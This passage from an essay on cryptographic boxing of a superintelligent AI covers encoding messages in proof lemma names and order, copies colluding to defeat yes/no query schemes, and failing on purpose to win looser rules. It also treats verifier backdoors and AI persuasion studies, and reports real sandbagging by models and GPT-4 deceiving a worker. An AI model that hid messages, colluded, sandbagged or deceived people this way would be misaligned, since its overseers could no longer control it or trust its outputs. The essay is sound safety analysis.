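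A long proof lets the AI send a much longer message. Lean accepts a proof whatever its lemmas (intermediate results) are named, so with 1,000 eight-letter names the AI can spell out 8,000 letters of English, well over 1,000 words. If somebody else picks the names, the AI can still choose the order of any lemmas that don't depend on one another. A hundred such lemmas can appear in 100! different orders, enough to encode 525 bits, or about 65 characters of ordinary text.

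| What the verifier accepts | Outputs that pass | Most that the choice can convey |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of 8,051, smaller first | 1 | 0 bits |
| The same factors in either order | 2 | 1 bit |
| One proof, with its 100 independent lemmas in any order | About 10^158 | 525 bits |
| One proof, with any eight-letter names for its 1,000 lemmas | About 10^11,320 | 37,600 bits |

These figures limit the size of a message but don't measure the harm it could do. A code hidden in the order of the lemmas has no effect unless a reader can decode it, and a sealed AI can't tell anyone how. But another copy of the same model might recognise the pattern, for instance if the operators asked it to summarise the proof. Other outputs, such as programs, could do harm without a reader if someone ran them. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano pointed out that a program that correctly predicts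 the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

The main danger is that the AI can pick the worst of the answers that pass. Suppose one in a million valid drug designs has a terrible side effect that the verifier doesn't test for. An operator who picked a valid design at random would almost certainly avoid the side effect, but a hostile AI could choose a design that has it. Taking away the AI's choice therefore helps only if most valid answers are safe. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer also wipe out humanity, so picking one at random would not help.

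### Forcing a single answer

The simplest defence is to ask only questions that have one correct answer. This suits factoring, but it rules out most requests for a design, a program or a proof. A length limit allows more kinds of question while still capping the information that the AI can convey, at 1,000 bits for example. However, hard problems often have long answers. A 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, would exceed any limit that a cautious operator might set.

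The operators can also have a program put the output into a standard form while it is still encrypted. For a proof, the program would delete all comments, rename the lemmas L1, L2 and so on, and sort them by a fixed rule. This removes all the freedom in the last two rows of the table. Mathematicians would find the result harder to learn from, because names and comments explain what each step is for. The AI could still choose between different arguments. Elisha Loomis collected more than 360 proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, so choosing one of them would convey over eight bits, and a long proof involves many such choices.

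In a follow-up post, Christiano proposed a way to remove these choices too. The operators put a series of yes-or-no questions to fresh copies of the AI and use the answers to assemble the shortest proof themselves, taking the alphabetically first if several are equally short. They never decrypt a proof that the AI has picked. A copy can produce a yes only by giving the verifier a proof that fits the question.

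Suppose the proof the operators are looking for is just three bits long, 101. They ask whether there is a proof of length 1 (no), length 2 (no) and length 3 (yes). Then they ask whether a three-bit proof starts with 0 (no, so it starts with 1), with 10 (yes) and with 100 (no). After six questions, they know the proof is 101.

This takes two questions per bit, so Anthropic's 73,000-line proof of VP ≠ VNP would need roughly 58 million questions, assuming 50 characters to a line. Christiano knew of a faster method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. The operators use the first 40 or so to find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range it could fall in. They then add random conditions, such as requiring an even number of 1s among a randomly chosen set of the proof's bits. Each condition rules out about half of the remaining proofs, so if a million proofs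 would pass the check, about 20 conditions leave only one. The operators use another 40 questions to find the right number of conditions, and can then safely decrypt the one proof that meets them all.

The faster method would take about 50 runs for Anthropic's proof. Each encrypted run would cost $1 million to $1 billion, so all of them together would cost $50 million to $50 billion.

The method also relies on each copy answering yes whenever it can. A commenter pointed out that the copies could all answer no until the questions reached the first proof containing a harmful message. The operators would then assemble that proof themselves, believing it was the shortest. Like Negozio's boxed judges, the copies could settle on this plan without communicating.

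In the discussion of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the commenter jimrandomh defended the scheme by arguing that each copy cared most about avoiding its own punishment, so none would sacrifice itself for the others. Vladimir Nesov replied that if the copies valued control over the real world at all, they would coordinate to get it. Christiano initially sided with jimrandomh but later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". A program that rewrites proofs in a standard form leaves the AI more freedom, but it doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation.

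### How many bits are too many?

A reader of Terrisse's 2023 plan for a cryptographic box suggested that 2^16 bits might not be enough for an AI to persuade somebody to release it. Terrisse disagreed, because 2^16 bits can hold 8,192 characters of ordinary text. If people examined the decrypted bits thoroughly, Terrisse expected even 256 to be too many. For comparison, the 1974 Arecibo message used 1,679 bits to depict a human figure, the solar system and the structure of DNA. Terrisse would not approve of building a superintelligence even if its makers planned to decrypt nothing.

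No experiment supports a limit of 256 bits, or any other limit. The people who won AI-box games while playing the AI typed for hours, whereas 256 bits is 32 characters. That is just enough for "I can cure your mother's cancer", which might tempt someone, but the AI would have to know about the reader's mother. The right limit also depends on the number of runs, because a hundred 256-bit answers add up to 3,200 characters. Operators who limit the length of each answer should also limit the number of runs.

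*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 proposal, replaces the threshold with a comparison between the scientific value of each bit researchers receive and the risk that the AI could use it to manipulate them. Researchers would estimate both, start with the tests that are most informative per bit, and skip any whose risk outweighs its value. An automated test that reports one percentage does much better by this standard than reading everything the AI writes. By the proposal's own account, bits are a crude unit, because people with time to think are harder to manipulate with the same amount of text. Nobody knows how to estimate the risk per bit for an AI more capable than any that exists, so for now the method can rank tests but can't show that any of them is safe.

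### Withholding a good answer

One commenter in 2010 compared a boxed AI to an inventor whom a dictator has locked in a dungeon and ordered to build a superweapon. The inventor could finish in a week, but builds impressive prototypes that don't work and keeps asking for more resources while looking for a way out. Another commenter replied that Christiano's AI could do none of this, because its jailers see nothing until the verdict and can't tell whether it is working at all.

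However, the AI doesn't need to make excuses if the operators make them for it. A third commenter thought giving no answer could well be the AI's best move, because the operators might try again with a similar AI and more resources. The operators might also raise the length limit or relax the verifier.

The operators can't tell whether the AI has failed or refused. Suppose they believe there is a 60% chance that it can solve the problem, and a 10% chance that it would hide a solution if it had one. After a no, the chance that it is hiding a solution is

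0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) ≈ 13%.

When an output fails the check, the AI is much more likely to have tried and failed than to have failed on purpose, so its operators could reasonably give the next copy more computing time. A hostile AI could therefore fail deliberately to get the next copy more time.

Let *a* be what the AI gains by answering under the strict rules, *b* what it gains if a later copy runs under looser ones, and *r* the chance that a no makes the operators loosen them. Withholding is worthwhile for the AI if

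*rb* > *a*.

The AI gains from a later run only if its goals extend beyond its own deletion. For an AI with such goals, strict limits on the output can be a reason to withhold an answer. When only one answer can pass, a hostile AI may gain nothing by giving it. In that case *a* is zero, and even a small chance that a later run will have looser rules makes withholding the better choice.

Some models have already underperformed on purpose. In tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, several models read a document implying that a high score in arithmetic would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Some, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately gave wrong answers.

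The operators can remove the incentive by reducing *r* to zero. Before the first run, they would settle on the verifier, the computing time and the number of attempts, and if every attempt failed, they would abandon the task. However, they would also abandon problems that the AI could honestly have solved with a little more time.

A sealed AI would also struggle to carry out a plan that spans several runs. It doesn't find out whether earlier copies failed or how the operators reacted, so it can't try one approach and then adjust it. In *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Mckernon and Shovelain make a more general argument for restricting what a boxed AI knows. They argue that an AI needs a certain amount of information about the outside world to achieve anything there, and that with less it can't succeed, however intelligent it is. They discuss an apparent counterexample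 in which a few bits are very valuable because they are the password to a long message. They answer that a password is useful only to someone who can then open the message.

This argument is weaker for a model that has learned from much of the internet, because it already knows a lot about people and may have read about earlier runs. If newspapers report that a company relaxed its verifier after three rejections, the next model trained on those reports will have a reason to withhold. The operators should therefore keep earlier results out of the AI's reference material and, if possible, out of its training data.

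### Influence without a message

The AI can also influence people without sending them anything. Christiano doubted that a quarantine would hold for long if the AI inside was doing productive work for society, and he expected people to let it out without it having to say anything. The GPT-4o protests, in which users campaigned for a model they missed, suggest that he was right to worry. Even if none of the AI's answers has ever passed the check, patients who believe that the next run will find a cure may press for looser rules.

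Two commenters in 2010 worried that the AI could take simulated people hostage. One suggested that it might create extraordinary people in its mind and use them as leverage. The other considered a case in which the operators are confident that the AI is willing to harm humanlike minds, can simulate such minds inside the box, and knows that the operators don't want them to suffer. Once the operators start the run, they have reason to fear that the people inside will die when it ends, or that the AI will torture them until it goes free. The commenter asked why using the box would then be better than not running the AI at all.

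Christiano replied that if an AI can manipulate our moral values without saying anything, the danger exists before anyone boxes it, and even before anyone can design it. He thought running it under encryption was no worse than its code existing. A critic agreed that the direct danger was much the same, but thought a running AI would have a stronger psychological effect on people because it is more tangible.

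The plan to hold simulated people hostage seems weak as blackmail. The AI can't tell the operators that it has hostages, and the run ends at a fixed time whatever they do. Torturing the simulated people could help the AI only if the operators would give in to suspicion alone, so if they decide beforehand to ignore the possibility, the AI has no reason to try it.

Even if the AI makes no threat, a run might contain minds that can suffer. The encryption would prevent anyone from checking, and the destruction rule would delete any such minds. Operators who take this possibility seriously have a moral reason not to start the run, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone manipulating them. Terrisse raised a related worry, that a malicious person could use a cryptographic box to imprison a conscious AI.

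### The people who set the rules

The protocol restricts what the boxed AI can send, but people still write the specification, choose the tasks and decide whether to order another run. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* treats each additional person who reads an AI's output as another point of failure. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's chatbot LaMDA in 2022. He came to believe it was a "sweet kid", made confidential information public and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google fired him. LaMDA was probably not trying to cause any of this. The proposal also predicts that overconfident managers will eventually force researchers to remove the safeguards.

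Other AI systems can talk to the people who set the rules, even though the boxed AI can't. A specification writer may ask a chatbot for advice or have it draft the whole text, and a small change can matter a great deal. Suppose the task is to factor a 600-digit number, and a chatbot suggests allowing spaces between the digits to make the answer easier to read. An answer of 600 digits has 599 gaps. If the boxed AI can choose whether to put a space in each gap, 2^599 different outputs pass the check, so it can send 599 bits, or about 75 characters, where it previously could send none.

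The operators might also ask an AI to write the verifier. If that AI and the boxed AI are copies of the same model, they could coordinate without communicating. The first could leave a flaw where it would look for one itself, and the second could look there. Reading the verifier's code may not be enough to find such a flaw. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run) that inserted a back door into a login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it also inserted the code that did this, so the back door didn't appear in the source code of either program.

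For factoring, people can write the verifier themselves in a few lines. For a proof checker, they could use software that predates the AI, or have a different AI write the checker and prove that it meets a specification written by people. An older checker would then verify that proof. This protects against a badly written verifier, but the people who write the specification still need to resist bad advice.

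### How persuasive are AI systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the best evidence on how well an AI adviser could change people's minds. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

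The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the policies in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 points less than the AI did. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They moved people by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI.

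The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, this number correlated strongly with how much people were persuaded, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

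An AI that can't converse would lose much of its advantage, but it could still persuade people with a single message. In a British study of nearly 77,000 people, published in 2025, a conversation with an AI changed opinions about 40% to 50% more than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message alone had roughly two-thirds of the effect. An accepted output with 525 spare bits has room for one short claim. Letting 200 words of free text through the verifier would remove much of the protection that sealing the AI was meant to provide.

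Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, people were more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same holds inside an institution, the people an AI could most easily get to act are those who already want to relax the rules.

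Other experiments measured donations and product choices. In the last of the four experiments on expert persuaders, an AI and 18 professional fundraisers each asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book, and one in five of the books was secretly sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when it appeared in search results, which is close to chance. They picked one 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted it, and 40.7% of the time when the chatbot promoted it more subtly. An AI adviser could steer an institution toward one verifier design over another in the same way.

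Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection if someone approves a specification the same afternoon or consults the same chatbot every day.

The participants were mostly paid volunteers with no rule to protect and little to lose, so we can't infer from these results how often a trained specification writer would give in. The results are also averages, and a hostile AI might need to persuade only one person. Finally, they are for models from 2025 and 2026, while the box is meant for a more capable AI.

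AI agents have also deceived people without being told to persuade anyone. Harvard Gazette reports that in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described security tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in which agents created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. These agents could contact people and read their replies, which a boxed AI can't do.

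An AI adviser may be able to do both. An institution could at least limit its advisers' replies to human length and speed, as the researchers did in the second debating experiment. The advisers would then lose their advantage over human experts but would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.
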